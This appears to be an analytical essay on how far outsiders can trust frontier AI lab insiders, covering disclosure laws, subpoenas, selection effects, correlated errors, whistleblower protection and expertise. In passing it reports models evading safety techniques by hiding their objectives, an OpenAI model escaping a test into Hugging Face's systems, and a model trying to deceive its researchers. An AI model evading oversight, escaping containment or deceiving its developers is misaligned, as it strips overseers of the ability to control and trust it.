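The risk of a lawsuit mostly deters companies from making optimistic claims and gives them a strong reason to add warnings. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic used about 94 of roughly 300 pages for risks to its business. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. These warnings are weaker evidence than they would be as ordinary statements against interest, because lawyers trying to list everything that might go wrong have little reason to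 leave one out. The specific warnings are more persuasive, since few companies would invent the admission that their ability to measure their own product's safety "may decline".

California's SB 53 requires large developers to file quarterly reports on their internal models, with information that they may never give investors. Each report summarises any assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer has made. A developer can set another reasonable schedule if it tells the state's Office of Emergency Services in writing, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's market value, so the embarrassment would probably matter more than the fine.

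The public can't read these summaries. Companies submit them confidentially, and Plural Policy, which tracks legislation, notes that the bill exempts them from public records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but an analysis for the California Legislature describes its contents as anonymised and aggregated. State officials may therefore become better informed while everyone else still has to rely on company statements. The companies also write the assessments themselves, so these could contain many sincere errors. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as relying on companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to check their claims. The law also has gaps in coverage. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that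 an incident at OpenAI fell outside it.

Subpoenas are better at exposing partial truths, because the investigator chooses the questions and can demand documents that people wrote before they knew outsiders would read them. The US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each subpoena was 50 pages long and asked for material on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, which is given under oath, so lying could be a crime.

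But the agency is investigating harm to consumers, so its lawyers may never ask how fast research is accelerating or what next year's models will do. It also generally keeps what it collects confidential. Investigators can have motives of their own, too. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably keep attracting more than its share of government scrutiny, and Curi thought the focus on its executives appeared to confirm this.

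The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports this, and wants Congress to obtain METR's full report and everything else that Anthropic and Amodei know. Congress could ask about strategy directly and publish the answers, but it had been slow to use this power. In August, TNW counted several letters and a request for a briefing, but no hearings or subpoenas. TNW also noted that every fact Congress was asking about had come from the blog of the company responsible.

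When outsiders question a company by letter, the company decides what to disclose. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about three safety incidents, and the company assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented them. Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 when it is justified to assume the worst about what a company withholds. If a company can prove how good its product is at no cost, the one with the best product will do so. Buyers then lower their opinion of the companies that stay silent, so the best of those has a reason to speak up, and so on until only the worst is silent. The argument fails if companies have some other reason for silence. Anthropic has a plausible one for its redactions to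 METR's report, the risk of helping competitors, so readers can infer little from the redactions alone about whether the missing evidence is good or bad for the company.

Outside verification is the only one of these checks that works against lies, self-deception and partial truth, provided the verifier can see enough and has no similar stake. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic partly provided this, but readers then had to trust METR. In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report, and Anthropic refused. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

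Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that Anthropic might have good commercial reasons not to publish the material, but said it could still show the material to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The committee has far less technical skill than METR and would need help to judge the evidence, but unlike METR, it doesn't need to stay on good terms with Anthropic to do its job.

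## Which insiders are heard, and how does that distort the picture?

Even if every insider were honest and had nothing to gain, the public would still hear from an unusual group. Only some researchers are willing to apply to frontier labs, labs hire only some of the applicants, some new hires soon leave, and journalists quote only a few of those who stay. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people who speak aren't a random sample of those who could have spoken. Each of these stages can introduce one, and the effects multiply.

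### From job application to newspaper

People who are very optimistic about present techniques are probably more likely to join the companies investing in them, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University suggested in Fortune (2025). Paying staff partly in shares adds to this, because a believer values the shares more than a sceptic does. Whether lab staff are more or less worried about danger than outsiders is harder to guess, because some worried researchers refuse to work at a lab while others join one to make the technology safer.

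*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier labs, four who used to, and nine academics. Participants at the labs said that "deep believers" often move there from universities. Most of the seven lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that automates AI research. The academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles.

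Labs also hire outside experts, which changes who is left outside. Eighteen people wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's report on California's AI law. By the time it came out in November 2026, one writer had moved to Anthropic and one adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI. If labs tend to hire the outsiders who agree with them most, the remaining outsiders will look more sceptical as a group, even if none of them has changed their mind.

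People who stay at a lab spend their days with colleagues who take fast progress seriously. All seven lab researchers told Field and colleagues that AI improving itself was a regular topic at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. A sceptic in that environment may be persuaded, or may tire of arguing and leave. Academics face the opposite pressure, so they aren't a neutral comparison group. One doctoral student said that raising such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

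Former employees in the news are probably more alarmed than former employees in general, because people who decide that AI is dangerous have a reason to warn others, while those who think it is overhyped can take another job without telling anyone why. The four former employees whom Field and colleagues interviewed had mixed views about how clear the path to automated research was.

Current staff usually need their employer's approval to give interviews, and a company is unlikely to pick someone who thinks its product is overrated or unsafe. Staff without approval can talk anonymously, as Mills's sources did in November, but then readers can't tell how typical they are.

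Journalists also favor famous people and striking claims. Narayanan and colleagues think reporters defer to industry leaders partly because Americans tend to equate wealth with intelligence. These leaders may not represent their own staff. In 2025 their forecasts were much bolder than those of the industry staff Murphy and colleagues surveyed, though few of those staff worked at frontier labs. English-language media also mostly quote insiders at American companies. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were focused on applications and just wanted to make money.

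A simple calculation shows how these stages combine:

odds that a quoted insider is a believer = odds among all researchers × the ratio at each stage

Suppose 30% of AI researchers expect very fast progress, and believers are somewhat more likely than sceptics to get through each stage.

| Stage | Believers' chance relative to sceptics' | Believers' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | – | 30% |
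| Join a lab | 3 times | 56% |
| Stay there | 1.5 times | 66% |
| Appear in the press | 2 times | 79% |

The ratios are invented, but none is extreme. A newspaper reader would find that about four in five insiders expected very fast progress, even though nobody had learned anything from working at a lab.

### Fifty colleagues, two witnesses

The value of agreement among insiders depends on how far their errors are related. If the errors are independent, those in opposite directions tend to cancel out, and the average of many estimates is very accurate. Asking more people doesn't remove the errors they share.

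Suppose n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The variance of the error in their average, a measure of its typical size squared, is then (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n times the variance for one person. Independent witnesses would reduce it to 1 divided by their number, so

effective number of independent witnesses = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

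Fifty employees whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count for 50 ÷ 25.5, or about two.

| Correlation between errors | 5 employees | 50 employees | 500 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A group of employees whose errors have a correlation of r can never count for more than 1 ÷ r independent witnesses, however large the group is. If the correlation is 0.5, the other 49 employees together add slightly less to the first employee's account than one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

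Several things could lead lab employees to make the same mistakes. They see the same internal graphs, hear the same arguments and may have joined because they already shared a view of the future. Participants in the study by Field and colleagues also said that people with similar affiliations tended to think alike, which would apply to academics as much as to lab staff.

The formula applies to shared errors, but people can also agree because they are right. If fifty employees have all read the same test result, they will report the same number, and it will probably be correct, but asking one of them would have been enough. Shared errors matter more when employees have to interpret the result or predict what will happen next year.

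Nobody seems to have measured how correlated lab employees' forecasting errors are. The correlation is probably well below 1, since Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of their company's speedup came from AI. One of the lab researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues also objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expected it to arrive much more gradually. To estimate the correlation, someone would have to collect forecasts from the same employees on many questions and check how often they were wrong in the same direction.

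### Changing your mind after joining

A researcher who expected fast progress before joining a lab, and still expects it afterwards, gives us little evidence about the lab's private information. They already held the belief, and it may be why they took the job. If a sceptic joins and then starts to expect fast progress, private information could be the reason.

A sceptic's conversion can be much stronger evidence than a believer's continued belief. Suppose 95% of believers would still believe after a year if the inside evidence for fast progress were strong, and 85% would if it were weak. Learning that a believer still believes then multiplies the odds that the evidence is strong by only 95/85, or about 1.1. If 40% of sceptics would convert when the evidence is strong and 10% when it is weak, learning that one has converted multiplies those odds by 4.

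New staff may also convert because of their colleagues, their shares or the news. If these influences meant that 50% of sceptics converted when the evidence was strong and 30% when it was weak, the ratio would fall to 1.7. An employee who becomes more sceptical after joining has gone against most of these pressures, so a change in that direction deserves more attention.

Outsiders change their minds too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same question about AI's impact on society twice, nine months apart. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point out of ten, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. Hardly any of them worked at frontier labs. If 15% of new lab employees raised their forecasts by a similar amount in their first nine months, we would have no reason to attribute the change to private information.

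There is very little evidence about how often working at a lab changes people's minds. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research writes in his post with Anders that some lab employees he knows have moderately changed their views on misalignment risk (the risk that AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend) because of inside information about how companies train models and deal with such problems. Other researchers at frontier labs told him that private information hadn't changed their views much. He doesn't say how many people were in each group, or whether those who changed their minds became more or less worried. Their answers are also only about danger, and private information might affect their views on the speed of progress quite differently.

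METR's team is a better documented case. Most of its members came to believe in an acceleration at Anthropic that they hadn't expected. They weren't Anthropic employees, so they had less reason to fit in. But the team was small, studied only one company, and discussed the evidence together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if the same number of people had changed their minds independently.

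Field and colleagues' interviews suggest another way that working at a lab could change people's minds. A former lab researcher said that people inside remember the arguments against further progress that others made two and four years earlier, and that these arguments "just turned out to be false". This is a reasonable thing to learn from, but most of it isn't secret, so an outsider who kept a list of failed objections could have learned the same lesson.

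### Permission to speak

Until May 2024, many former OpenAI employees weren't free to criticise the company. OpenAI routinely had departing staff sign agreements never to disparage it, and they stood to lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they did, according to a letter to the company from the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024. He risked about $2 million, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative says was 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI removed the policy after press coverage.

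While these agreements were in force, the public could infer almost nothing from the silence of former employees. Someone who had seen nothing alarming would have stayed quiet, and so would someone who had seen a lot but wanted to keep their shares. Those who did speak out were mostly people who felt very strongly or could afford to lose the money.

In June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up anonymous channels to their boards, regulators and an independent organisation. They accepted that, once such channels existed, staff should use them before going public.

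The signatures show how much harder it was for current employees to speak. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI may have given its staff more to complain about, or the signatories may just have recruited people they knew.

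According to the letter, ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many risks from AI didn't yet involve breaking the law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fixes this. It bans contracts and policies that stop employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Employees need reasonable cause to believe there is such a risk or violation, and can report it to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority over them at work. Those recipients don't include journalists, so the law may do more to inform officials than the public.

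The protection is also narrow. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible, so it now mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out most engineers. The reported risk must also be "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

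They prefer Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, which would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. To show what such a law would change, Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government.

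These AI laws do little to protect someone who knows that a company is misleading people about its release plans or computing power. Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, so Anthropic's staff have had better protection on some strategic questions since the company listed its shares in November.

According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, some labs publish their whistleblowing policies and support legal protections, while others have a reputation for cracking down on dissenters. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both updated their policies, but had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one responded with a cease-and-desist letter. The public may therefore hear the most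 insider criticism about the companies that are most tolerant of it.

Even good rules may not change who speaks. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their policies, draws on interviews suggesting that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. Staff also watch what happens to colleagues. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the case may discourage others from speaking up even if it wasn't retaliation, because almost nobody can prove whether it was.

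### Did the whistleblowers know anything new?

Narayanan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that whistleblowers had revealed new facts about OpenAI's safety processes but little about how dangerous its models were. The record up to then mostly supports them. The Right to Warn letter mentions risks as serious as human extinction, but the evidence it cites is public statements by companies, governments and other experts. William Saunders (2024), who signed the letter, told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He also testified that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its best models, which is alarming evidence about its security but not about what the models themselves might do.

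However, the letter is poor evidence that its signatories had nothing more to tell. They were asking for permission to disclose risks, and they agreed that confidential information should not be released unnecessarily. They might have published a similar letter whether or not they had seen something frightening in a test. Narayanan and colleagues needed a case where insiders were free to reveal what they knew about the models and still had only speculation to offer.

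Facts about a company's process can also change a reasonable estimate of danger. If a company can't keep its own engineers from stealing a model, outsiders should think theft more likely, even if they learn nothing new about the model. Facts about process may be more useful for strategic questions, because they help predict whether a company will hold back a model that fails its tests.

It is also harder to argue now that insiders know nothing important about the danger. In 2026 the public learned that a model had escaped from a test, that GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and that staff at two labs thought some unreleased models might never be safe enough to sell. These are facts about models or judgments based on using them. But much of this came from company disclosures and anonymous sources rather than from people who resigned in protest, so the whistleblowers'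 own record hasn't improved much.

### Did selection pick the right people?

Selection can bias the evidence from insiders, but it may also have brought the best judges into the labs. In 2020 few researchers thought that larger language models would soon do much of a programmer's job. Those who did had good reason to join OpenAI, and later Anthropic, and AI then progressed faster than nearly everyone else expected. On this view, lab staff agree with each other because the labs attracted people who understood where AI was going, so their early belief is not a reason to discount what they say.

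This argument has some merit, because joining early was a risky bet on an unpopular view. But it was largely one bet, and some people who win a bet are just lucky. Suppose that of 1,000 researchers, 100 are unusually good judges of technology, and that 60% of the good judges and 20% of the other 900 expected fast progress. If the labs hired only from the resulting 60 good judges and 180 others, 25% of their staff would be good judges, compared with 10% of all researchers. The other 75% of the staff would have been right by luck.

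A second correct forecast, on an unrelated question, would help a lot in identifying the good judges. At the same success rates, 36 of the 60 good judges would be right again, and so would 36 of the 180 others, so half of the people who were right twice would be good judges. Another correct forecast of fast AI progress wouldn't count, because it is related to the first. Questions on which enthusiasts tend to be wrong, such as how soon AI will affect employment, would be more useful.

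The argument is also much weaker for recent recruits. Someone who joined in 2026 didn't need foresight to see that AI was improving quickly, and may have come for the salary. If joining early was a sign of good judgment, early employees should forecast better than late ones, even when both have the same information.

To separate judgment from private information, researchers would need forecasts that people made before they joined a lab. If future employees were already more accurate than similar researchers who never joined, then people with good judgment were more likely to end up at labs. If they became more accurate than those researchers only after joining, access to private information is a more likely explanation. The best comparison group would be people who turned down an offer, since the lab also thought they were good enough to hire. Superforecasters have passed a test of this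 general kind, staying accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, according to research cited in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

No published survey makes this comparison for lab staff. Field and colleagues come closest, but they compared opinions rather than accuracy. Of the 182 people they invited, only 25 (14%) took part, and ten of those were found through personal networks and recommendations. They also used Claude, a frontier lab's model, to sort the interviews into categories. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals, about 18 of whom worked in industry, and didn't report frontier-lab staff separately.

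Karger and colleagues surveyed 27 people from AI companies, including some start-ups, alongside economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Differences between the groups were small compared with disagreements within them. Among industry and policy experts combined, the middle half put the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 between 16.5% and 60%. Field and colleagues found a divide between labs and universities, but the two findings could both be right despite the apparent conflict. Field and colleagues sought out people with views on self-improving AI, while Karger and colleagues sampled company staff at random and asked for probabilities. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so who chose to respond could also have strongly affected their results.

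AIWI and Coventry University are running an anonymous survey of employees at six labs, but it covers their concerns and what stops them from speaking up, and it has no comparison group. The labs could collect much better data cheaply. They could ask every candidate for a few forecasts tied to specific dates before making an offer, then ask the same questions a year later of those who accepted and those who didn't.

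## Does private information make builders experts on strategy?

Someone can know important facts about a frontier lab without being good at working out what they imply. That person is a witness, who has the facts because of where they were or what somebody showed them. An expert can interpret such facts, including new ones.

People can witness an event without having the expertise to judge what it shows. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a high-speed train into a flask for transporting spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said that if this didn't convince people, nothing would. But most people who saw the crash couldn't tell what it proved. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) reports that other experts noticed special features of the test, which meant that it didn't show the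 method of transport was safe.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) defines expertise as a large stock of true beliefs about a subject, together with the skill to apply them to new questions. An employee who reads the test scores of an unreleased model adds to their stock of facts. To be an expert on strategy, they would also have to be good at answering questions such as how rivals, customers and governments will respond to that model.

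It's easier to check a witness than an expert. Goldman imagines a juror who didn't see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. A listener can likewise ask whether an employee works on the right team and saw the test result themselves. Goldman also imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. You can reasonably believe the description until you open your eyes and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. An engineer talking about a rival's plans may be nearly as badly placed to know, but sound just as confident as when talking about their own work.

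### The case for listening to builders

Builders, the people who train and run frontier models, have a strong claim to be heard on questions that depend on facts only they have. Without those facts, an outside strategist may reason well from a false premise. For example, an adviser might tell a government that it has two years to write rules for automated AI research, because the best public model seems to be two years away from doing it. If a lab already has an unreleased model that is a year ahead, the rules will come a year late, however much the adviser knows about legislation.

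*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) gives a more general version of this argument. An epistemic trespasser is an expert who passes judgment outside their own field. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel Prizes in chemistry and peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment. Tests found that it didn't work as he claimed. According to Ballantyne, an expert needs enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and Pauling's skill in chemistry didn't give him either in medicine.

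Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for instance, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Ballantyne calls such questions hybridized, and most questions about AI strategy seem to be hybridized too. Engineers who answer them without knowing any economics are trespassing, as are economists who answer them without the labs' evidence.

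The economist may have a defence. Ballantyne describes a mechanic who can diagnose an engine with a five-minute test or one that takes several hours. If the quick test is reliable enough, the mechanic can reasonably skip the other. Public trends are a quick test of AI progress, and outsiders have used them to forecast some benchmark scores quite accurately. But outsiders couldn't tell from these trends whether extra training compute explained Anthropic's acceleration, because answering that required confidential figures.

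Builders' lack of formal training in strategy is a poor reason to ignore them. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated hill farms in Cumbria, in north-west England. Local farmers had kept sheep near a nuclear plant for decades and knew how the animals grazed and how rainwater behaved on the hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that the farmers belonged in the core-set, the small group whose work bears directly on a scientific dispute, because they had relevant experience that the scientists lacked. An engineer who has watched successive models take over parts of a research team's work may also have learned things that a policy degree does not teach.

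### What happens if the facts change hands?

Collins and Evans then imagine that some London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained a right to be consulted about the sheep, but no new knowledge of them. Similarly, authority over a lab gives its owners and directors a say in what the company does, and often some knowledge of its plans, but it doesn't make them good judges of technology or politics.

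Suppose a lab gives an economic historian all its test scores, forecasts and contracts. The builders then lose any advantage that came only from knowing those facts. If they still judge strategic questions better than the historian, they must be more skilled or know something that wasn't in the files.

METR's study of Anthropic was a partial version of this handover, and Anthropic's researchers were about as unsure as METR's. That suggests builders don't gain much from long familiarity with such evidence. But METR's staff already knew a lot about AI, so we can't infer that a historian would have done equally well.

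A lab's files also contain little information about states, markets or institutions. A builder may know that a model can do an accountant's work, but firms might still refuse to let it sign off their accounts because of liability, regulation or habit. The builder could learn about these obstacles, but would need sources other than private test scores.

The research that Ballantyne reviews suggests that builders' general reasoning skills may not carry over to strategy. Children in Brazil could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street, but couldn't solve similar problems on paper at school. In another study, experimenters asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on board. About three-quarters gave a number, and one child who answered 36 explained that adding was the kind of thing you do in problems like this.

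An AI researcher might make a similar mistake by assuming that hospitals' adoption of AI will follow the same sort of curve as benchmark scores. Skills transfer better when two problems work in the same way. In one experiment, schoolboys shot at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the target's depth changed. A lab's chief executive has spent years raising money and negotiating with suppliers, so their views on AI investment probably deserve more weight than their views on arms control.

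Ballantyne thinks experts who trespass on another field should be cautious until they have a track record there. If a classical pianist claims to play jazz without having studied it, we should ask to hear them play it. But nobody has much of a track record on the politics of automated AI research, not even the scholars whose field it supposedly is. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a fair question for anyone who wants to exclude builders from AI strategy, a subject that hardly existed ten years ago.

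Levy and Varley take a position between these two in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how to defer and to whom. A builder who has studied what economists think about the adoption of new technology, and can explain where AI might differ, has a much better claim to be heard than one who has not studied it.

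### Knowledge that comes from doing the work

The handover to the historian might also fail because builders may know things that they can't write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

In a well-known example from physics, a Canadian defence laboratory first operated a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, in 1968. The design stayed secret for two years, and then other laboratories tried to copy it. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, writes that anyone who had already built one could make a simple version in a few days. But groups with only written instructions failed, and needed to visit people who had a working laser or talk with them at length. Even the original builders couldn't say exactly what they were doing right.

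Western physicists had similar trouble repeating Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. It took them about twenty years, partly because they lacked the Russians' tacit knowledge, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000). One missing detail, described in a Nature editorial, was the source of the grease on the thread that held the crystal. The Russians' paper mentioned the grease but didn't explain that one of them sometimes applied it by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear.

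AI researchers presumably have tacit knowledge too, such as a sense of when a training run is going wrong or which experiment is worth the compute. Someone who has worked with a company's managers for years may also be able to tell which deadlines they take seriously. An outsider who only reads the files would miss all this.

However, tacit knowledge is mostly about the work that produced it. The laser's inventors learned how to build lasers, but they couldn't have worked out from that how many the army would buy. A researcher's feel for training runs should help them judge what the next model will be able to do, but it won't help them much to predict how China will respond.

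Outsiders can also acquire some of this understanding without doing the work. Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it competently with people who do it. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo, 2024) argues that people with interactional expertise can make sound technical judgments, as many managers and sports coaches do. Specialists also depend on interactional expertise, since few could do most of their colleagues' jobs.

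Interactional expertise takes long immersion, so a politician won't get it from an afternoon's briefing. It's also hard to tell who has it. One physicist complained to Collins and Evans that after two years a project manager still didn't really know what detecting gravitational waves involved. Another manager insisted that coordinating such a project was more technically sophisticated than working in the lab. Collins and Evans think such managers need to have done similar work in a related science. Strategists who once trained models at a university might get more out of a lab's files than strategists who have never trained any.

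Capable people can sometimes get far without any contact with insiders. According to Nautilus, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, at least on paper. Building the bomb would have required practical skills that the experiment didn't test, but a government worried about which countries might get the bomb would have learned a lot from the design alone. Strategists usually need to know what someone could build, but they don't need to be able to build it themselves.

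An appeal to tacit knowledge can also protect a false claim. In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that listening to Mozart temporarily improved people's scores on reasoning tests. According to The New York Times (2026), when many other researchers couldn't find the effect, Rauscher replied that they weren't good enough at running the experiment. Scientists eventually found little evidence that the effect exists. A builder who tells critics they'd understand if they had trained a large model may be right, but Rauscher could have made much the same defense.

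Sometimes an observer can discover what a skilled person can't explain. The New York Times describes a technician, Charlie Low, whose experiments worked so well that colleagues said she had magic hands. Cameras showed she was accidentally letting one reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90, which improved the result. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the lasers and the sapphire, doubted that recording would reveal much in fields where scientists don't agree on which experiments are informative. Frontier AI research may be such a field, which would make builders' tacit knowledge harder to extract.

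### Splitting up a forecast

A forecast can combine questions on which different people have standing. Take the chance that AI research is automated by a given date, without companies or governments slowing it down enough to miss that date. We can write it as

chance = technically feasible × companies don't hold back × governments don't intervene

Each factor assumes that the ones before it hold. The numbers here are only illustrative.

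| Factor | Chance | Who has standing |
|---|---|---|
| Automation is technically feasible by the date | 0.5 | Builders, and evaluators who have seen their evidence |
| Companies don't hold back, if it is feasible | 0.6 | Executives on their own company; economists and students of corporate behaviour on the industry |
| Governments don't intervene, if companies go ahead | 0.7 | Officials, historians and policy scholars |

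Together these give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. If private evidence raises technical feasibility from 0.5 to 0.8, the result rises to about 0.34, a large change that an outsider without the evidence would have missed. But even if builders were certain that automation was feasible, the result would be only 0.42.

People who accept the builders' 0.8 can still disagree widely about politics. Someone who puts the chance that governments don't intervene at 0.3 gets an overall forecast of 0.14, while someone who puts it at 0.9 gets 0.43. Builders' private information does almost nothing to settle this disagreement, because officials have the private information about government and most builders are outsiders there.

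Builders' claim to expertise on company behaviour is more mixed. An executive knows their own company's intentions far better than an economist does. If one willing company is enough to automate AI research by the date, an executive who is sure their company will go ahead has nearly settled the question of company behaviour. They learn much less from being sure it will stop, because a rival might continue.

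Raising feasibility to 0.8 and leaving the other factors unchanged is a political judgment. The evidence that impressed the builders might also alarm their managers and, later, some governments. If the chance that companies don't hold back and the chance that governments don't intervene both fell to 0.5, the result would be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, slightly lower than before the new evidence. Or governments might have so little time to react that they become less likely to intervene. Builders have no special ability to tell which of these is more likely.

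Ballantyne suggests that experts can avoid trespassing by making their claims conditional. A builder could say there is an 80% chance of automation by the date if nobody intervenes, and leave the probability of intervention to others. The conditional claim is more modest than an overall forecast of 34%, though it sounds bolder.

Someone still has to combine what the two fields know. Collins and Evans argue that only one side needs to understand the other's field well enough to discuss it, and that this side should then take responsibility for combining the knowledge. This could be a policy scholar who has spent a year talking to engineers or an engineer who has spent a year among diplomats. Ballantyne similarly recommends collaboration, because a colleague from the other field can test an answer before anyone relies on it.

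### Evidence that listeners can't see

Builders often can't show the evidence behind their part of the forecast. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to decide which expert to trust, and secrecy weakens most of them.

| What the listener can go by | What secrecy does to it |
|---|---|
| The speaker's arguments | The listener gets a conclusion or an outline, and critics can't answer the rest |
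| Agreement from other experts | It counts for little unless they have seen the evidence |
| Credentials and reputation | They still show competence, but not that this evidence is strong |
| Interests and biases | The listener can still see them, but can't check whether they distorted the result |
| Track record | The listener can use past secret claims only if the facts later came out |

Most people can't judge a mathematical proof either, but mathematicians can, and a novice can watch how they react. Goldman thinks novices can also learn from a debate. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. But an insider with secret evidence can answer every objection by saying that the critic hasn't seen the evidence, so winning a debate this way doesn't show that the insider knows more.

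Other people's agreement is useful only if they would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Suppose a listener starts with a 50% chance that automation is technically feasible by the date, and a lab then announces that secret evidence points to automation by then. If labs would say this 80% of the time when automation was feasible by then and 40% when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the listener's probability rises to 67%. The overall result in the forecast above becomes 0.28, about halfway between 0.21 and 0.34.

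Now suppose an independent expert examines the evidence and agrees. If such an expert would endorse 80% of true announcements and 40% of false ones, that is another ratio of 2, and the listener's confidence rises to 80%. But if experts who have seen only the press release endorse 60% of announcements whether or not they are true, their agreement adds nothing, however many of them agree. This is Goldman's main point about counting experts. It also explains why an open claim deserves more deference, because many people have had the chance to find a mistake in it, and their failure to find one is evidence for it.

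Ballantyne also asks why, if someone's evidence is conclusive, other experts still disagree. People can easily answer that their evidence is secret, and sometimes that is the right explanation, but someone with weak evidence could say the same thing.

A listener should also expect a summary to sound more certain than the evidence behind it. Collins and Evans describe how scientific results seem more certain to people further from the research, who hear mainly the conclusion and little about the doubts and failed experiments that the scientists remember. A minister who hears that a lab's internal evidence "shows" something should ask whether the people who collected it agree, and how confident they are.

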